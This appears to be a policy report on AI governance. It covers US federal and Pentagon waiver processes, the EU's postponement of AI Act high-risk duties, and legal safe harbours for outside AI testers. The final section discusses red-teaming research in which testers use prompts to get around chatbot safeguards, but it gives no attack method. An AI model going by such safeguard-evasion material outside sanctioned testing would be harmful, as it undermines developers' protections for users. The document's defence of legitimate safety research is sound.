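The Paperwork Reduction Act can conflict with the AI rules. OMB requires agencies to collect feedback on high-impact AI, but in the same memorandum it advises them to check first whether they need its clearance under the act. The shortage of experts also hinders both building and testing AI systems, since the same people are often qualified to do either.

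Procurement also causes problems that waiving AI safeguards would not fix. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies. In one case, the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some of a mapping model's results with state partners because it had not secured the data rights in the contract, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, so the next buyer could make the same mistake.

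### Two complaints about the safeguards

The Mercatus Center's *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?*, a comment on the draft of the 2024 memorandum, argues that heavy procedural requirements push agencies back to older technology that may be worse. In its example, an agency that relies only on human translators cannot serve everyone in real time, so people who speak little English wait while officials assess translation software. The comment proposes a way for the staff who write code and contracts to report needless rules to someone who can change them.

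The argument is sound, and OMB has accepted part of it. Agencies must now assess the effects of "using or not using AI" and compare the system's benefits with those of the existing process. It is much less certain how often the rules cause this harm. The Mercatus comment itself says it was unclear whether the proposed practices would be burdensome. The four AI uses that VA withdrew could be examples, but the published accounts do not show whether the tools were useful but lacked paperwork or did not work.

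The opposite complaint is that agencies under pressure to deploy will fill in the forms without examining much. The inspector general's findings at VA, NASA's unfinished review, and an inventory form made mostly of multiple-choice questions all support this complaint. Both complaints can be true of the same assessment, since a project may wait weeks for a document that nobody uses to make a decision.

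Part of the trouble may come from where reviewers are placed in the organization. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials at six German public bodies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Data-protection, security and accessibility reviewers usually worked in separate units and could veto a project. Project teams went to them when a project changed, for example when it used a new kind of data or moved from prototype to wider use. The teams then often spent a long time redefining the project to get approval, after which oversight generally stopped.

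Several officials called the relationship between teams and reviewers adversarial. Some teams cut back their plans before reviewers had seen them, which Schmitz and colleagues call "self-censorship". A record of rejected projects would not include the ideas these teams dropped. Some of those ideas were presumably bad, and a review should lead teams to drop bad ideas early, but teams guessing at a reviewer's objections will also drop good ones.

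German officials reported better results where reviewers joined the project's steering team from the start. The evidence is thin, since it comes from six interviews with people from one training course that the lead researcher coordinated, and German agencies work under different laws from American ones. The finding is still plausible, because a reviewer who sees the design early can ask for a small change instead of a new project. Such a reviewer may also come to want the project to succeed, and Schmitz and colleagues conclude that some central oversight should probably remain.

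## The Pentagon's board for waiving AI requirements

OMB's rules for civilian agencies do not cover national security systems, and the Pentagon has a much looser process for waiving its own requirements. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In it he told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those not set by a law passed by Congress.

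Hegseth also listed the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate, including security authorisations, test and evaluation, contracting rules, and limits on data sharing. He wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing which models to buy. He wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system does what people intend.

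### What the two main checks catch

A security authorisation is the same approval that civilian agencies need before they use a system. Assessors look for problems such as known software flaws, weak passwords, or ways sensitive data could leak to an outside company, but they don't check whether a model gives good advice.

An operational test checks whether equipment works when ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. It might show that a targeting aid fails in smoke, or that tired operators accept whatever it recommends. Even a perfectly secure system can have these problems and select the wrong building. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer to them. They report that US forces used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets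 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

### What the board cannot waive

The board can't waive the federal laws that require operational and live-fire testing of major weapons or the statute that requires agencies to secure their information systems. It also can't waive constitutional limits on searches or the laws on surveillance, which apply to the military regardless of what a contract permits.

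The board can apparently waive the procedures that the department has added to the legal requirements, such as the form a security assessment takes or the tests an office requires for a chatbot. For much AI software, those procedures provide most of the protection, because the testing laws were written with major weapons programmes in mind.

The department is still adding safeguards of this kind. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that an instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a human to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical code, and requires teams to record which models they used. But the instruction is department policy, and nothing in Hegseth's memorandum prevents the board from waiving it.

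Hegseth also did not specify whether the board could bypass the waiver procedure in Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the deputy secretary decides whether to waive its requirements.

### How the board is designed

Hegseth assigned only one official to the board, Emil Michael, the under secretary who sets it up. The memorandum doesn't require a tester or a security official to sit on it. In a speech three days later, Hegseth described a "barrier removal SWAT team" inside Michael's office that could take obstacles to the deputy secretary, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Michael also receives monthly progress reports on the strategy's seven flagship projects, so the office responsible for speed also decides which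 checks to drop. He also leads the CTO Action Group, which has a similar job and is described in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

It also doesn't require the board to write down its reasons, attach conditions, set an expiry date or notify anyone. By contrast, officials who refuse a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.

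Other national security waivers are stricter. Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) reports that after the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products in a contract dispute, it allowed exemptions only under tight conditions. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but let agency heads make temporary exceptions. Congress has also required notice of any waiver of the autonomous-weapons directive, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*.

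| Waiver | Grounds and conditions | Time limit | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier Removal Board | None stated | None stated | Nobody named |
| Exemption from the Anthropic ban | Mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and a plan to reduce the risk | Not reported | Not reported |
| Exception to NSPM-11's order to end contracts | Necessary for national security, with risk mitigation and extra oversight | One year | Two presidential assistants, within 30 days |
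| Waiver of the autonomous-weapons directive | Urgent military need | No maximum, but the notice must give an expected duration | Congress's defence committees, within 30 days |

The board may have stricter internal rules that the department has not published. The public record does not show who sits on it, how often it has met, which requirements it has waived, or whether a waiver has led to harm. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues more broadly that the public lacks even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe they are.

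Hegseth told his staff to track how fast projects deploy, how long each operational cycle takes, how much people use the systems, and their "mission impact". A good measure of mission impact would show when a system made missions go wrong. But he did not ask anyone to count errors, near misses, security breaches or civilian casualties, and project leaders whose funding depends on use and impact have little reason to report them voluntarily.

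### Deployment times

The department has moved more slowly than it promised. GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In January Hegseth announced that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join "later this month". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both models arrived on 31 August, more than seven months later. Both had cleared the department's security level for sensitive unclassified data, so any waivers the board granted did not exempt them from that check.

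Other figures look better. On 1 May the department raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. That month, Michael said the department's AI users had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year (Smith 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). But according to Kane and Chaudhry, the flagship projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations, and as of mid-August the department had not commented on their status.

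None of this shows whether the department meets its 30-day target. To check, outsiders would need the date each model version reached each network. The number of users also doesn't measure how often the systems were wrong.

### A smaller test office

Seven months before he created the board, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The armed services run their own tests, but this office sets policy and oversees the testing of major programmes. It had 94 staff in May 2025, and Hegseth ordered a reduction to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, to remove what he called "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" (Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025)).

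GAO reviewed the cuts in June 2026 and found that the office had 126 authorised civilian positions before them and had recovered to only 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed testing or cancellation. Its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes, which bypass some of the usual steps, and staff told GAO that they were now covering weapons outside their expertise. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented flaws, but identified no case of this happening.

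The public would now have a harder time finding such a case. By August 2026 the office had taken its annual reports off the open internet, although the law requires it to publish them. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to compile a list of the military's weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That danger is real, but the department could have addressed it by redacting the sensitive findings.

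### Tillipman's objection

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, argues in *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026) that the memorandum turns safeguards from a baseline into negotiable exceptions. Previously, a project was tested unless someone could justify skipping the test. Once leaders call testing a blocker, the official who wants the test has to defend the delay to a board whose purpose is to remove barriers.

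Her second point is that the department is losing the people who would have to make these judgments. A waiver system can work if experienced staff know which requirements matter in a given case, but retirements, buyouts and layoffs have thinned the department's acquisition workforce. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions of all kinds in 2025 without the legally required analysis of the effects. Tillipman expects the department's capacity for oversight to fall further behind its power to waive requirements as more people leave. In Kirkland's *Professor* (2026), an interview for the trade publication WashingtonExec, she added that the memorandum mentions no compensating controls, such as closer monitoring of a system whose test was waived.

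Tillipman is criticizing a document, and she has no record of bad waivers to support her criticism. The requirements also stay in force until the board waives them. A board that dropped pointless forms and kept useful tests would improve on the old system. If it logged its decisions, the department could see which rules it waived repeatedly and repeal them for everyone. Without a log, her concern about the design stands, because outsiders can't tell careful waivers from careless ones.

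### The department's case

The department replies that delay also causes deaths. Troops with an outdated system may miss an attack that a newer one would have detected. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the related argument that the side which fields innovations faster can impose compounding burdens on its enemy.

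Even critics such as Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon should have removed these barriers long ago. The deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, complained in October that outdated procedures for classifying documents trap vital data, and the Air Force has cited a backlog of about 140 million paper pages (ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*).

The argument for speed is strongest for equipment such as drones and jammers, where an enemy can adapt within weeks. It is much weaker for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, which staff can use to fill in travel forms, yet the 30-day target applies to both. Speed can also be counterproductive, because, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has identified how it fails, and then stop using it.

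Faster approval doesn't always require a waiver. The General Services Administration and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency still put their systems through the security check but cut the time for approval from a year to a month, according to Federal News Network's *Reporter's Notebook*.

### Who sets limits on use

In the January memorandum, Hegseth also ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which stops vendors from forbidding any use of their products that the law allows.

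Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack without human intervention. In February Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which in practice bars defence contractors from doing business with it. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August, but in September the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case. In October, 17 former national security officials urged the appeals court to rehear that case (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

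Michael objects to vendor limits partly for practical reasons. He said that some existing contracts contained dozens of restrictions, and that a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator broke the terms (iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*). He also argued that no company should set policy beyond what Congress has passed. He has a point, since voters can't remove a company's executives. But his principle leaves policy choices to the Pentagon where Congress has passed few laws.

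OpenAI's agreement, for example, limits similar uses but ties those limits to existing law and policy, which the government interprets. If OpenAI disagrees with that interpretation, its legal remedies may come months or years after the contested use, as Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. OpenAI also keeps technical controls that could block a use as it happens, but its disclosed terms do not settle what happens if those controls block a lawful use.

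If vendors can't add limits and the board can waive the department's own, the only firm limits left are the ones in law.

### NSPM-11 and Congress

President Trump's NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials had until 3 September to update the autonomous-weapons directive and write a governance policy for AI in national security systems. The policy was to be consistent with the civilian rules to the extent officials thought appropriate. They had until 3 October to submit common testing methods.

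Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 identifies no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it. This is slightly too harsh, because the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency have to produce the test methods. But none of them is clearly responsible for checking each new model against those methods before it goes into use. NSPM-11 also sets no conditions on the Barrier Removal Board, although it limits its own exceptions to one year.

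Congress added more requirements in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, mostly on slow timetables. The Pentagon must finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and use it on its major AI systems by January 2028. A board that meets every month could hold more than a dozen meetings before the framework is finished. A "major" system has at least 500 users a year, so the requirement may not cover a targeting tool that only a few dozen analysts use.

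The act also requires a security framework for AI contractors, in which the department must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing risk. In his memorandum, issued a few weeks after the act, Hegseth had already decided which should take priority. A committee of senior officials must report to Congress on advanced AI by 31 January 2027, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the committee existed.

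As of July, the House and Senate drafts of the next defence act would both add rules on autonomous weapons. The House draft would require procedures to identify the human commander responsible for each use of force.

The duty to notify Congress of waivers covers only the autonomous-weapons directive. Congress could extend it to every security or testing requirement that the board waives, with the same 30-day deadline and statement of reasons and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a further notice whenever an autonomous-weapons waiver outlasts its expected duration, and the board's waivers need the same follow-up. The notices would take little time to write, and a classified annex could hold anything an enemy might exploit.

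## The European Union's delay of its high-risk AI rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the European Union's (EU's) AI Act to postpone a set of requirements for high-risk AI six days before the first were due. The delay applies to everyone, whereas the Pentagon's board can waive requirements one project at a time.

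The AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed that August. The longest list of duties covers "high-risk" systems. Those duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and a year later to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

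### What the Act requires of a hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses it to decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the seller is the provider and the employer is the deployer, and the provider has most of the duties.

The provider must work out how the tool could harm people, for instance by marking down women who took career breaks, and reduce those risks. Its training and test data must meet quality criteria, and it must check for biases that could lead to discrimination. But a company can't tell whether its rankings disadvantage an ethnic group without data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law generally forbids it to process. The Act makes an exception where synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and the provider must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias.

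The provider also writes technical documentation, builds the tool so that it keeps logs, and gives the employer instructions. The tool must be accurate, robust and secure, and a person must be able to oversee it. The employer must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training, competence and support.

The last step is the conformity assessment, in which the provider demonstrates that the system meets the requirements. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Providers of hiring software assess their own systems, so nobody outside the company approves the tool before it goes on sale. Authorities can demand the documents later, and the provider must monitor the tool and report serious incidents. These include deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, as Osborne Clarke's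 *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### Late standards and missing authorities

The Act does not specify how accurate a hiring tool must be, or how large a gap between men's and women's rankings is acceptable. The EU usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but one that does is legally presumed to comply.

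According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, a year before the Act had its final text. It did not update the request to match that text until June 2025. The standards bodies missed the deadline of 31 August 2025.

The Commission's guidance was late too. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) listed 12 sets of guidelines still to come, including one on which systems count as high-risk.

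Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act and approve outside assessors, known as notified bodies. Many missed that deadline, so a company that needs an outside assessment may have to wait or pay an assessor in another country. The hiring tool doesn't need an outside assessment, but its documentation is of little use to job applicants if there is no authority to read it.

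Public authorities and standards bodies therefore caused much of the problem. Companies that wanted to comply could not be sure what would count as compliance. The US government's 2026 reviews of AI models created the same difficulty because their criteria were unpublished.

### Eight months from proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start once standards or other support were ready, or on a final date even if they were not. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no options it could meaningfully compare.

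The European Parliament agreed its position on 26 March 2026 and began negotiating the same day with the Council, which represents the member governments, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a deal expected in late April slipped because of a dispute over products already covered by EU safety law. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Until then, companies had to prepare for the original deadline even though it would probably be postponed.

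Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's conditional start with fixed dates.

| What applies | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
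| At least one AI sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Fixed dates have an advantage over the Commission's version, which made the start date depend on the standards. Companies help write those standards, so some of them would have had a reason to work slowly.

The delay also lets some systems stay exempt after the new start dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. The Omnibus clarifies that if one unit of a model is on sale by then, later units of the same model are exempt too. Europe's data protection authorities warned that a postponement would therefore leave more systems outside the rules, as Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus* explains. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt as long as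 its design doesn't change significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Like the FDA's old rule on medical software, this exemption gives a company a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed.

### What became simpler

Smaller firms can use a shorter form for their technical documentation, and assessors must accept it. The smallest companies could already run a simplified quality management system, and the Omnibus extends this to most small and medium-sized firms. All companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but the Omnibus no longer requires them to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

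The Commission also wanted to drop a registration rule. Under the original Act, a provider that decided its system was not high-risk, even though its use was on the Act's list, had to enter the system in a public database. A provider can decide this if, for example, the system only does preparatory work. Software that puts CVs into a common format might qualify, while software that ranks the applicants probably would not. The Commission estimated that registration took 2.5 hours and cost €100 per company, so scrapping the rule would save at most €148,500 a year across the EU.

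The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) that without registration, companies would have a reason to claim the exemption too freely. OMB's rules give US agencies a similar incentive. Parliament and the Council kept the registration but shortened the form, so a provider no longer has to summarise its reasons in public. The provider must still document those reasons, and authorities can ask to see them. The small saving does not justify the change, because a customer or journalist can now see that a company claimed the exemption but not why.

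The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, may open its own sandbox for systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms. The European sandboxes are mainly for developing and testing a system before it goes on sale, under a plan agreed with the authority. Data protection authorities help supervise any use of personal data. The sandboxes could help companies work out what the rules mean, but a small trial can prove little about safety, as Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals shows. The national sandboxes don't have to open until four months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

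The remaining simplifications deal with overlaps in product law. AI in machinery will come under the machinery rules, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can grant exemptions from parts of the AI Act where existing law protects people at least as well. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

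### What became stricter

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. Apps that do this are often called "nudification" apps. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A company breaks the ban if it sells a system for this purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the company has no reasonable safeguards against it. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the material. Where national law permits, the ban on child abuse material allows police work and allows experts to test a system's safeguards.

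Some enforcement will also be tougher. Once the high-risk duties apply, authorities will be able to fine a company that supplies the model used in a hiring tool if it won't agree in writing to share what the tool's provider needs to comply.

### The Commission's cost estimates

In 2021 the Commission estimated that the high-risk duties would cost a company with ordinary business procedures at most about €10,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases. Across the EU, it expected compliance to cost up to €100–500 million a year and verification about €100 million, if standards were available.

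The Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to follow some of the rules early, to find out how much the missing standards would add to their costs. It received 44 responses in September 2025. On the question about standards, 20% expected their costs to rise by over 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission estimated the average rise at 34%, which would mean that a delay saves €68–204 million a year.

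This estimate is fragile. The percentages are only possible if 15 or 30 companies answered the question. The Commission doesn't show how it reached 34%, but one gets exactly that number by taking the midpoint of each range, counting the top group as 80%, and assuming companies that gave no figure expected no increase. Leaving those companies out raises the average to about 57% and the avoided cost to €113–340 million. But companies facing new duties have a reason to give high estimates. The Commission did most of the analysis in-house, so industry did not pay for it, but the analysis depends on figures that industry supplied.

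More than half of the Omnibus's projected savings of €297–433 million had little to do with high-risk systems. About €223 million came from removing companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, on the assumption that the duty cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000 a year. Since Parliament and the Council kept a softer duty, some of those savings may never be realised. The savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) cover a much wider package of digital laws.

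The Commission did not estimate how much the delay would harm job applicants, borrowers or students. In its proposal, it expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights. In the accompanying staff document, it conceded that the benefits for those rights could come later, and called this proportionate.

### Who wanted the delay

Public authorities and companies of all sizes worried about the timetable. In one Commission consultation, 77.5% of companies developing AI named the timetable as their main difficulty, because standards and guidance were late. But when the Commission asked smaller firms about their problems with the Act, only 18% named access to standards and guidance, while 30% named uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied, a problem that a delay alone doesn't solve.

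Charities, campaign groups, trade unions and members of the public warned against weakening the Act. Consumer groups and even some standards bodies argued that delaying the rules would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

Many member states wanted the AI Office to take over more supervision, because they lacked money and had to compete with private companies for experts. The Commission calculated that 55 staff at EU level could replace at least 117 in national authorities. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms.

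The data protection authorities accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective". They asked lawmakers to keep any delay short and to consider keeping the original date for certain duties, such as transparency (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They had more success on other points, since the final law keeps the registration requirement and still allows companies to use sensitive data to look for bias only when "strictly necessary".

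### Whether duties can work without standards

Supporters of the delay argue that imposing duties before standards exist burdens companies and protects nobody. The burden is real, though estimates of its size are weak. A small company might pay lawyers to guess what "accurate" means, then pay again when the standard defines it differently.

The claim that the duties would have protected nobody is much less convincing. Without a European standard, a provider can still keep logs, record where its training data came from, and compare how its tool ranks men and women, and an employer can still train the recruiter who uses the tool. These steps would help applicants even if nobody had settled how large a gap between men's and women's rankings is acceptable.

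Parliament and the Council showed this with the ban on nudification apps, which requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That phrase is as vague as many in the high-risk rules, yet the ban took effect about four months after the Omnibus, without waiting for a harmonised standard. The comparison isn't perfect, because an inspector can recognise a forbidden image more easily than a biased ranking. Still, the EU could have started the simpler high-risk duties on time and postponed those that depend on agreed measurements. Companies might have had to redo some paperwork, and countries without an authority would have enforced nothing at first, but the Commission should have compared this option with a full delay.

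### A reward for waiting

Opponents say the delay rewards companies that prepared late, and they are right about the incentive. A provider that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained no legal advantage over a rival that waited. The rival also got 16 more months to launch products under the exemption for existing systems. No one knows how many companies stopped preparing.

The same thing could happen again in 2027. The Omnibus sets the Commission a few deadlines, including 2 September 2027 for a template for monitoring plans, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin. For most other support, a non-binding recital says that it should be in place "in due time". The Act already lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" where standards are missing. A firm date for adopting them, well before December 2027, would make a second postponement harder to justify.

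### The law that applies in the meantime

People still have some legal protection during the delay. EU law on data protection, consumer protection and product safety still applies alongside the AI Act, and member states may keep or introduce stronger protection for workers. A rejected job applicant can still bring a discrimination claim and ask the employer what personal data it holds about them. Data protection law also restricts decisions made entirely by software. The AI Act's earlier bans remain in force, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, have applied since 2 August 2026.

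The delay leaves a smaller gap in oversight for products than for hiring. A medical device that contains AI still has to meet EU device rules before anyone can sell it, but there is no comparable check for software that ranks job applicants.

Discrimination law mostly works after the harm has occurred, and only if the applicant suspects something. Someone who receives a standard rejection letter may not know that software ranked the applications, let alone that it ranks people with foreign names lower. The postponed duties would have required the provider to look for that pattern before selling the tool, and the employer to tell applicants that it was using the tool. If the provider launches the tool before December 2027 and never significantly changes it, private employers may be able to use it for years without either duty applying.

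## Legal protection for people who test AI systems

The EU's ban on AI-made child abuse material lets experts test a system's safeguards where national law permits. The UK had no clear exception for such testing. The Internet Watch Foundation, or IWF (2025), a charity that finds such material and gets it removed, explained that anyone checking whether an AI tool could produce it might commit an offence if the tool did. This stopped developers from finding out whether their products would produce it.

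Company rules cause a milder form of the same problem. AI developers forbid users to seek harmful output, but safety researchers have to make much the same requests as criminals who want that output. Researchers work under their real names and need to keep their accounts, so the rules deter them more than the criminals. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a contract, not to punish or sue people who meet stated conditions.

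### What an outside tester risks

The most immediate risk is losing an account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most of them at Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator copied existing work. It gave no warning or reason, and the artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in fees. Only three of the seven developers the paper compares appeared to have an appeals process. A suspension can also end a researcher's other projects that need the same account.

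This evidence comes largely from conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who were too worried to start. The number of tests that never took place is therefore unknown. But most of the research they knew of used either Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and run without an account, or those of OpenAI, whose enforcement was often lax.

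A tester could also face a lawsuit. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or in ways that exceed it, and many violations are also crimes. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues' AI example is an argument OpenAI made when the *New York Times* sued it over copyright, not a lawsuit against a researcher. OpenAI responded that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

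In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind private companies, and it covers the search for security flaws, which may not include testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside security testers, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

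The most serious risk for testers is prosecution for producing illegal material. A developer can promise not to sue them, but it can't make a crime legal. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to address this risk, by statute if necessary.

### The 2024 proposal

For the other risks, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary commitments. One was a legal safe harbour, under which a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive the terms of service that forbid it, and bring no claim under computer misuse or copyright laws. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.

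In return, the researcher would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research, but each reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought removing that discretion was most important, because otherwise a company embarrassed by a finding would decide whether the researcher had acted in good faith.

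A developer that promises not to sue researchers could still suspend their accounts, so the proposal also included a technical safe harbour. In one version, universities or non-profits would vet researchers, give them access through traceable keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had played a similar role in research on Meta's user data. In the other version, the developer would keep control of access but would explain any suspension and offer an appeal, ideally to independent reviewers. The first version does more to prevent favouritism, though a developer could still choose only partners unlikely to criticise it.

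OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft, although the exact scope remained unclear. In June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the argument to the federal government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

Researchers had asked for an exemption from Section 1201 of US copyright law to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. That October, the Librarian of Congress, who makes the decision, refused the request on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The office accepted that the research mattered but found that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. That was a fair reading of the account suspensions, and it left the companies to resolve the problem.

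### What companies have adopted since

Progress since then has been patchy. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The safe harbour that IBM (2025) published that month covers people looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability", so it has the same gap as the Justice Department's policy.

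In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which its customers can adopt. An adopter agrees to take no legal action over good-faith tests, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party pursues claims against them. These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but they apply only to systems the adopter owns or controls. If a bank builds its chatbot on another company's model, the bank can authorise tests of the chatbot but can't promise that the model's developer will tolerate them.

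OpenAI began paying for reports of safety problems in March 2026. The programme accepts issues that "pose meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). These include some dangers from AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The magazine also reports that OpenAI's older security programme had rewarded 409 findings since April 2023. OpenAI is stricter about who can test for biological risks. Testers must apply, be selected by OpenAI and sign a confidentiality agreement.

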